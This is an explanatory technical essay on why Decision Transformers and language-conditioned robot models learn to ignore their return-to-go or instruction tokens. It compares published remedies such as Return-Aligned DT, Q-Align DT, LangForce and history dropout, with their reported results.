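$$\frac{\pi(a \mid \ell, v)}{p(a \mid v)} = \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

Here $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of an action, and the right side measures how much the action helps someone guess the instruction. Both equal one if the policy ignores the instruction, so raising the average of their logarithm should make actions depend on the instruction.

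Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and generate movements only from the network's output at those tokens. Each position in the sequence can use information only from earlier ones, so the queries can use both the image and the instruction if they come after the instruction, but only the image if they come before it. Training uses both orders, but the working robot always receives the instruction before the queries.

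The training loss doesn't quite match the identity. Its extra term rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image and from queries that come before the instruction. Those queries are computed only from the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction. For an ideal predictor, the two sides of the comparison would be equal whatever the robot did. If the extra term helps, it may do so by changing how the network represents images and language.

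LangForce raised the average score on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, though the paper's discussion of this comparison also gives the final figure as 63.5%. Adding the queries alone brought the average to 57.5%, training with both orders raised it to 61.3%, and the extra term accounted for the rest. On RoboCasa, the score rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With LangForce, a real robot arm picked up a red block, a colour absent from its demonstrations, in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary network.

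The RoboCasa results don't show that the gain came from better use of informative instructions. On four tasks that begin with an object on a plate, the ordinary network scored 58.5% with instructions and 42.0% without, so the instructions helped a lot, but LangForce also scored 58.5%. On five tasks that begin with an object on a tray, the ordinary network scored 39.2% with instructions and 44.8% without, so the instructions gave no benefit, yet LangForce scored 47.2%. Differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance in groups of this size. The ordinary network may also have learned to use the instructions well in the plate tasks, which would leave LangForce little to improve.

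In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. One type of test moves the objects and keeps the instruction. Another names a different object in the instruction but keeps the scene, which a model can use as a substitute for the instruction. The table shows success rates averaged over four sets of tasks. APT is also the name of their own method, and $\pi_{0.5}$ is a widely used robot model.

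| Model | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, whole network trained | 27% | 28% |

LangForce handled changed instructions much better than $\pi_{0.5}$ but did worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing actions to depend on language made the robot neglect what it saw. The two models differ in other ways, so the lower score may have another cause. A robot that fails after its instruction changes may have understood the new request but been unable to carry it out. Recording whether it performs the old task instead would distinguish this from ignoring the new instruction.

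APT first trains the movement-generating part of the network on images alone. It then adds layers, includes the instruction as an input and trains the full model. The same researchers' 2025 method also learned actions from images first, but it kept that part fixed while a second part scored proposed actions against the instruction. In a separate pick-and-place test, APT's first stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with new objects and from 66% to 92% with new containers.

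Starting training without instructions makes a robot follow them better, but Korbak and colleagues found that a model leaked less personal information the earlier they introduced tags. Its leak score was 0.0013 when they used tags from the start, 0.0018 when they added them halfway through training and 0.0023 when they added them for the last tenth. A "good" tag is a new symbol, and a model that gets it late has less time to learn what it means. A robot model, by contrast, often starts with a good grasp of language but no ability to generate movements. Xu and colleagues argue that training an untrained movement generator together with the language network damages the language network, and that learning the movements first reduces the damage.

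Lin and colleagues leave out the images instead. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, each with a description, and train the model to predict the movement from the description and the robot's state. This resembles hiding a Decision Transformer's history so that it has to learn from the return-to-go. Combined with ordinary pretraining, the image-free training raised success on real robot tasks to 83.3%, which is 45 percentage points higher than with no pretraining. Part of that gain would come from any useful pretraining, but the image-free data also helped more than ordinary data when they used each alone.

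### What takes the token's place

The cases differ in what the token adds and in how completely something else can replace it.

| Case | What the token adds | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| RTG in a DT | The return still to come and a clue to the behaviour policy | Earlier moves and the current state |
| Quality tag on a sentence | The quality of words not yet written | Earlier sentences, but only partly |
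| Grammar tags | The rules behind the sentence | The text, once it is long enough |
| "Good" after a worse answer | How the better answer should differ | The earlier answer, where the two agree |
| Instruction, one task per scene | Almost nothing | The first image |
| Instruction, several tasks per scene | Which task to do | Later images, once the robot has begun |

A scene only partly resembles a DT's history, because it is not a record of the policy's past behaviour. At the start of an episode, a DT has no earlier moves to learn from, so its RTG usually adds the most then. A robot already sees the objects in the first frame, so its instruction can be redundant from the start. That first image doesn't depend on anything the robot has done, but later images show the results of its movements and so are closer to a history.

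The link between scene and instruction comes from how people collected the data. Lian and colleagues recommend recording several tasks in each scene, so that the model needs the instruction to tell which task to do. This requires no change to the model. The link between a player's moves and returns is harder to break, because skilled players tend to make good moves and collect high returns. Someone could record players who change their level of play partway through an episode, but ordinary recordings contain few such cases.

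Robot models can also fail because they lose, during training, the understanding of language they started with. Lian and colleagues found that their ordinary network produced gibberish in reply to plain text questions after it had learned to control a robot. If such a robot doesn't respond to an instruction, the scene may have made the instruction redundant, or the network may no longer understand it. A DT can't fail in this second way, because an RTG is only a number whose meaning the DT learns from its own training data.

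## What makes a model respond to the token again?

Redesigning a Decision Transformer (DT) can make it easier for the return-to-go (RTG) to influence the action. But if using the RTG hardly lowers the training loss, the network can still learn to ignore it, and only a different loss or different data would change this. Researchers can test whether a remedy restores users' control by sweeping the target return; a higher best score doesn't show this. The table sorts five designs by these points.

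| Design | What it does with the RTG | New training loss? | Tests whether returns follow the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-Aligned DT (Tanaka and colleagues) | Gives RTGs their own attention and lets them rescale the other tokens | No | Yes |
| Decoupled DT (*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*) | Applies only the latest RTG, just before predicting the action | No | No |
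| SlimDT (Wang and colleagues) | Mixes RTGs into the states | No | No |
| Unified DT (Tian and Chen) | Merges RTG, state and previous action into one token | No | No |
| Q-Align DT (Yang and Zhang) | Keeps the RTG tokens and penalises responses in the wrong direction | Yes | Yes |

### A separate path for the return

Tanaka and colleagues based Return-Aligned DT on their hypothesis that states and actions take attention away from the RTGs. The model splits its input into one sequence of RTGs and another of states and actions. In each layer, it applies ordinary self-attention among the states and actions, then uses the RTGs to modify the result.

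The RTGs act partly through a separate attention step. The states and actions supply the queries, but only the RTGs supply keys and values, so the RTGs always receive all of the attention. This produces a vector $z_i$ for each state or action vector $x_i$, and the network combines the two:

$$x_i' = x_i + (1+\lambda_i) \otimes z_i, \qquad \lambda_i = W[z_i; x_i] + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means component-wise multiplication. $W$ and $b$ start at zero, so training begins with plain addition and can then strengthen or weaken each component of the return signal.

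The RTGs also act through adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN). Ordinary layer normalisation (LN) rescales a vector so that its components have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In adaLN, a condition sets the scale and shift:

$$x_j' = (1+\gamma(\hat{R}_j)) \otimes \text{LN}(x_j) + \beta(\hat{R}_j)$$

Small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the RTG of the same timestep. Return-Aligned DT does this after each of the three parts of a layer, so a three-layer network applies the current RTG nine times.

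The network can still learn to ignore the RTG. The separate attention step could produce nearly the same vector for every return, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ could stay at zero, where they start. Since the loss is the same as an ordinary DT's, training strengthens the new path only as far as it helps predict recorded actions.

The results fit this limit. The table shows errors averaged over four robots. On this scale, a policy that ignores its target has an error of at least 28.6.

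| Data | DT | Return-Aligned DT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-Replay | 12.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Medium-Expert | 17.3 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 | 30% |

The new path helped most on Medium-Replay, where recordings differ widely in their returns. On HalfCheetah's Medium data, which comes from a single policy, the error only fell from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven distribution of returns in that dataset. But on the Medium data for Hopper and Walker, the error fell by more than half, so even recordings from one policy can contain information about returns that an ordinary DT fails to use.

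The paper's introduction reports that errors fell by 54.9% on the robots and 34.4% on Atari, but its results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%. Averaging the individual errors gives reductions of 45% and 69%, so the introduction probably gives the share of the error that remained. The Atari average depends heavily on Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7. Without Qbert, the Atari reduction is 49%.

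### Which part of the new path does the work?

Tanaka and colleagues also tested partial versions of the model. The table shows each version's error as a percentage of DT's. The robot results use Medium-Replay data.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Breakout | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attention, plain addition | 74 | 85 | 99 | 87 | 72 | 86 | 26 | 86 |
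| Separate attention, learned scaling | 42 | 32 | 93 | 63 | 57 | 59 | 24 | 81 |
| adaLN only | 19 | 28 | 59 | 56 | 61 | 91 | 24 | 95 |
| Full model | 15 | 25 | 36 | 50 | 55 | 51 | 22 | 49 |

On the robot tasks, adaLN alone produced most of the improvement. This supports Kumar and colleagues' 2019 decision to multiply the target into the network's intermediate layers. Separate attention mattered more on Pong and Seaquest. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the long delays between actions and rewards in Atari games, which make a longer record of RTGs useful.

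Yang and Zhang retrained Return-Aligned DT with its official code and found a smaller advantage over DT. Across nine datasets, its errors average 18.4 (their paper prints 18.58), compared with 21.4 for DT. Its error was much higher than DT's on HalfCheetah's Medium-Replay data, at 50.2 against 30.9. On the other eight datasets, its error averaged 14.4 and DT's averaged 20.2.

In the sweep by Tanaka and colleagues, Return-Aligned DT had an error of 1.8 on the same HalfCheetah data, its best result anywhere. They kept the targets within the range of the data, whereas Yang and Zhang went up to an expert's score. The best score that Yang and Zhang list for Return-Aligned DT on this dataset is 41.3. An agent that scored 41.3 at every target would have an error of about 30 in their sweep, so an error of 50 means that the agent scored far below its best at many targets. A network that depends strongly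 on its RTG probably also reacts strongly to values it never received in training, and some of those reactions are harmful. A DT that mostly ignores the RTG avoids this problem.

### Using only the latest return

Return-Aligned DT still processes every RTG in the window. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that only the latest one matters, because the earlier ones add only a record of past rewards.

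If the agent can't observe the environment fully, it can maintain a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation. Rewards don't appear in the update, so the old RTGs add nothing to the belief.

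This argument assumes that rewards add no information about the environment beyond what the observations show. The paper acknowledges that past rewards can help when this assumption is false. They may also make learning easier when two states look alike but earn very different rewards. In both cases, the paper recommends adding the reward to the observation instead of giving it its own token.

Decoupled DT therefore feeds only states and actions to the transformer, which shortens the sequence from $3K$ tokens to $2K$. The output at the current state then passes through one adaLN step. A single linear layer computes the scale and shift from the latest RTG, and a final network predicts the action.

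The decoupled version averaged 82.6 over nine datasets, compared with 75.0 for DT. Hopper's Medium dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, accounted for 45% of the total gain. Masking the old RTGs without making any other change gave an average of 75.3. A more complicated, two-layer adaLN step lowered the Hopper score from 99.4 to 90.3. In the puzzle game 2048, the ordinary, masked and decoupled versions all scored 0.93.

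These tests measure scores at a high target, not how the model responds when the target changes. The large gain on Hopper came from single-policy data, where the transformer may just have become better at predicting actions from states and earlier actions. Training the same network without its adaLN step would show how much of the score depends on the RTG.

Tanaka and colleagues come closest to a sweep for this design. Their version with only adaLN had errors 41% to 81% lower than DT's on the robots. But the result may not hold for Decoupled DT, which applies the RTG once at the end, because their version applied it repeatedly inside every layer.

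### When the new path can't carry the target

SlimDT, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, also removes the RTG tokens and mixes the returns into the state vectors, either before or after the transformer. On the simulated robots, adaLN after the transformer worked best, which is Decoupled DT's design. SlimDT's robot results don't independently confirm Decoupled DT's, because the two papers share most of their authors and report identical scores on all nine datasets.

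Its new results come from Adroit, where a simulated hand manipulates objects such as a pen, a hammer or a door. Wang and colleagues write that adaLN did not work well there, but they give no figures. They suspect that past rewards contain information that the states lack, because rewards in these tasks can jump after a tiny change of state. adaLN gives each state only the RTG of its own timestep.

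They therefore tried other ways to mix in the returns. Encoding the RTG as a longer vector and attaching it to the state gave an average score of 45.6, compared with 32.2 for DT. The best of eight attention-based versions averaged 48.3. The headline figure of 53.1 is higher because it comes from choosing the best version separately for each task.

If the code follows the published equations, the version that averaged 48.3 can't respond to the target at all. Its keys come from the RTGs, while its queries and values come from the states. The encoding of the RTGs is linear, so a change of target adds the same vector $u$ to every key. The product of a query and a key then becomes

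$$q_i \cdot (k_j + u) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot u$$

The extra term is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it and the attention scores don't change. The values don't depend on the RTGs either. The network can use the differences between RTGs, which are past rewards, but the target return doesn't affect the action. This version still produced three of the six Adroit scores in the headline average. Testing a range of target returns would have exposed the problem.

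Wang and colleagues also tried taking queries from the states and both keys and values from the RTGs, as Return-Aligned DT does, but this performed poorly. They think this is because an RTG contains little information. Another possible reason is that their equation replaces each state with a mixture of returns, whereas Return-Aligned DT adds that mixture to the state and so keeps the state's information.

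Tian and Chen merge the RTG, the state and the previous action into one token at each timestep, so attention can't favour a state over its RTG. But a linear layer merges them, and training can still give the RTG almost no weight in that layer. The average score on the nine robot datasets rose from 74.7 for DT to 80.1. Tian and Chen report the best score over six targets, so their results don't show whether the model follows any of the others.

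### A loss that penalises wrong responses

Yang and Zhang changed the training loss. Their Q-Align DT uses a Q-function $Q(s,a)$, learned by a second network called a critic. If the user asks for a higher return, the critic's estimate for the chosen action should not fall:

$$\frac{\partial\, Q(s, \pi(s, \hat{R}))}{\partial \hat{R}} \ge 0$$

Computing this derivative directly would be slow, so the training program runs the DT twice on each recorded window. One run uses the recorded RTGs, and the other adds a random number $\delta$ to all of them. If the predicted actions are $\hat{a}_i$ and $\hat{a}_i^\delta$, the change in estimated value is $D_i = Q(s_i, \hat{a}_i^\delta) - Q(s_i, \hat{a}_i)$. The total loss is

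$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}} + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sgn}(\delta)\, D_i < 0\right] |D_i|$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ is the squared error in predicting the recorded actions and states. If $\delta$ is positive and the critic's value for the original action is 50, a new action with a value of 45 gets a penalty of $5\lambda$, and one with a value of 55 gets none. Training holds the original action's value fixed and corrects only the action for the shifted RTGs.

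The shifts are very large. On the robots, $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 10,000 or 15,000, while an expert's return is only about 3,200 on Hopper and 12,100 on HalfCheetah. Most comparisons therefore pair a recorded history with a target far from anything in the data. The recordings don't show what the agent should do in such cases, but the critic can indicate whether an action is better or worse. When Yang and Zhang reduced the standard deviation to 500 on HalfCheetah's Medium data, the best score fell from 65.5 to 43.3, about the same as DT's.

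The penalty doesn't strictly require the model to respond to the RTG. If the model ignores the RTG, both runs give the same action, so $D_i$ is zero and there is nothing to penalise. Yang and Zhang's theory allows for this. They count the policies that never choose a lower-valued action for a higher target. With ten actions of different values and ten target returns, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign actions to targets in each state without this restriction, and 92,378 with it. Ten of those 92,378 choose the same action for every target.

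Their theory also explains only a modest improvement. The error in the bound they use grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, and the restriction in this example would lower that factor by about 16%.

The penalty probably works because the rest of the loss already makes actions differ wherever the RTG helps prediction. The penalty can then put those differences in the right order and extend them to other targets. Random variation between the two runs, such as from dropout, might also start a response, since training corrects this variation only when it goes the wrong way.

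Yang and Zhang tried a stronger loss that also rewarded the model for making correct differences larger. This loss does require a response to the token, but performance dropped sharply on two of the three robots. The best score on the Medium data fell from 102.5 to 42.9 for Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 for Walker. The model could keep lowering this loss indefinitely by choosing actions that the critic overrates, whereas the original penalty stops applying once the order is right.

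### Does the incentive matter more than the route?

The next table gives the average errors in Yang and Zhang's sweep, where a policy that ignores its target has an error of at least 28.9. QT also uses a critic, but it trains the model towards highly valued actions regardless of the target.

| Data | DT | Return-Aligned DT | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-Replay | 20.3 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 11.4 |
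| Medium | 25.3 | 19.6 | 32.6 | 9.0 |
| Medium-Expert | 18.5 | 12.0 | 35.4 | 6.6 |
| All nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

Q-Align DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and Return-Aligned DT on the other two, both Hopper datasets. QT's high error shows that adding a critic isn't enough to restore control. The model also has to use the critic to rank its responses to different targets.

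Q-Align DT also changes how information from the token reaches the output, by applying a convolution over six neighbouring tokens to the queries, keys and values. Yang and Zhang tested the two changes separately.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| DT | 21.4 |
| DT with convolution | 19.3 |
| DT with the new loss | 12.8 |
| Both | 9.1 |

The loss alone reduced the error by 40% and the convolution alone by 10%. But with the loss already in place, adding the convolution removed 29% of the remaining error. A better path for the token's information seems to help more when training pushes the network to use it. Differences in network size may affect this comparison, since Q-Align DT normally has a larger network than the official DT and the paper doesn't give the size of the intermediate versions.

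Some of Q-Align DT's lower error comes from reaching higher scores rather than from following targets more closely. On HalfCheetah's Medium data, DT's best score is 42.6. If it matched every target up to that score and stayed there for higher ones, its error in this sweep would still be 25.1, compared with its actual error of 29.2. Q-Align DT's best score is 65.3, and the same calculation gives 11.8, compared with an actual error of 12.4. Q-Align DT follows the target almost perfectly up to its limit, but most of its lead over DT on this dataset comes from the higher limit. The higher limit would not have been enough if the model had ignored the target, since a policy that always scored 65.3 would have an error of about 33.

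When models had to run HalfCheetah at a set speed, Q-Align DT did far better than the others at speeds between 0 and 3, but its lead was smaller at speeds from 4 to 10. Over 1,000 steps, it lost an average of 1,638 points, compared with 2,218 for Return-Aligned DT and 2,543 for DT. At a target speed of 6, the other two models did slightly better. They may run at about that speed whatever the target, because the weaker policy in their data does.

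### What happens when the critic is wrong?

The critic needs to judge actions that the recordings rarely contain. Yang and Zhang first train it on the dataset and then continue to train it alongside the DT. In simplified form, each update moves $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

$$r_t + 0.99\, Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}, \hat{R}_{t+1} + \Delta)\big)$$

The positive number $\Delta$ makes the DT choose its next action as if the user wanted more than the recorded return, so the critic learns the value of the DT's better behaviour. Without this shift, the critic would mostly learn the value of the recorded behaviour and give poor guidance about how to improve on it.

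Alignment depends heavily on this joint training. With a critic that stopped learning after the first stage, the average error rose from 9.1 to 23.1, worse than an ordinary DT's. Most of the harm occurred at low targets. In plots for Walker and HalfCheetah, the agent failed within the first few steps and collected almost nothing, even when the target was well above zero. Setting $\Delta$ close to zero caused a similar collapse on HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang suggest that many different behaviours lead to low returns and that the critic can't distinguish their values well.

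They also tested the method with a noisy critic and concluded that it doesn't need an accurate one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the critic's estimates lowered the best score only from 65.5 to 63.4 on HalfCheetah and from 95.1 to 90.7 on Walker. But this test measured scores, not alignment. Random noise tends to average out during training, whereas a critic that consistently overrates an unfamiliar action would push the DT in the same wrong direction each time.

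The critic ranks returns less accurately when rewards come only at the end of a task. On Hopper's Medium data, the correlation between the critic's ranking of returns and the true ranking was 0.94. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only if it reaches a goal, the correlation was 0.36 on one dataset and 0.26 on another. Yang and Zhang acknowledge this limitation and report scores for these mazes but no alignment errors. The critic also makes training slower. A standard run took 6 hours and 22 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 36 minutes for DT.

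### Adding recordings in which the policy changes

A developer could also change the data so that the history no longer predicts what comes next. In the earlier example of a good and a bad policy, if the tag is always correct, it adds only 0.00003 nats of information after five moves to the right, because the history already identifies the good policy.

If the agent switches to the bad policy at the next step in 1% of recordings with such a history, and the tag changes to "low" when it does, the tag is worth 0.017 nats, over 500 times as much. If the agent switches in 10% of these recordings, the tag is worth 0.15 nats. A small share of recordings in which the tag conflicts with the history can therefore create a strong incentive to use the token, with no change to the network or the loss function.

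When the return-to-go (RTG) token changes partway through a training recording, the actions that follow have to match the new value. If a developer attached random RTGs to existing recordings, the same action would appear with many different targets, and the network would learn that the RTG is a poor guide to the action. Collecting suitable recordings requires an agent whose skill can change partway through an episode.

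Without new recordings, a developer could stitch existing ones together at a shared state and recalculate the RTGs, so that a weak history is followed by strong play and a high return. This is valid if the current state contains everything that affects the future. But on robots with continuous states, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, and joining them at similar states may create physically impossible movements.

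### Hiding the history during training

History dropout makes the token more useful without new data by hiding earlier states and actions in some training examples. Researchers use word dropout in a similar way against posterior collapse. In the version of the example where the tag is right 95% of the time, the tag is worth an average of 0.0005 nats after ten steps. Hiding the whole history in a quarter of the training examples would raise that average to about 0.07 nats.

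The network may still learn to use the token only when the history is missing. Randomly hiding individual steps makes that distinction harder to learn, because the network then trains on histories with any number of steps missing.

Hiding the history may lower scores only slightly on standard robots, since the RvS network of Emmons and colleagues scored nearly as well as DT without it. But RvS didn't produce intermediate returns on Walker, and we can't expect history dropout to produce them where the recordings contain few examples.

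A useful test would be to train the same Decision Transformer at several dropout rates, then evaluate each model on a range of targets with the full history visible. The target should also change partway through some episodes, to detect models that use the token only at the start.

### Amplifying the response after training

Classifier-free guidance leaves the history intact and strengthens the token's effect when the model runs. During training, the developer blanks out the token in some examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At test time, the program compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

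$$p_w(a \mid h, \hat{R}) \;\propto\; p(a \mid h) \left( \frac{p(a \mid h, \hat{R})}{p(a \mid h)} \right)^{w}$$

A guidance weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and larger weights amplify the token's influence. For a model that predicts a single continuous action, the equivalent is to start from the action predicted without the token and move towards the action predicted with it by $w$ times the distance between them.

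Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) applied guidance to offline reinforcement learning in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision Making?* Their Decision Diffuser gradually turns random noise into a sequence of future states, conditioned on the desired return. A second network then predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. They request the highest return on their scale to get good behaviour, which tests peak performance rather than return alignment.

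Guidance can amplify a weak response but can't create one. In the example with the 95% accurate tag, after two moves to the right, a "low" tag lowers the probability of another from 0.89 to 0.75, and a guidance weight of 3 lowers it further to 0.28. After five moves to the right, however, the predictions with and without the tag are so close that it would take a weight of about 800 to bring the probability down to 0.5. At such a weight, tiny errors in the network's predictions would outweigh the tag's effect. If the network ignores the tag completely, the ratio in the formula is always one, so no weight makes a difference.

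A larger response can also make the agent overcorrect and miss its target. In the game where each move to the right earns one point, suppose a model is playing like the good policy and a user asks it for 80 points with 100 steps left. The correct probability of moving right is 0.8, and the prediction without the target is about 0.9. A weight of 2 would lower the probability to 0.64, too low for the requested return. The RTG would correct some of this later, because each missed reward raises the average reward needed per remaining step. A developer who wants the agent to match the requested return, and not just get the highest one, would need to choose the weight by testing a range of targets.
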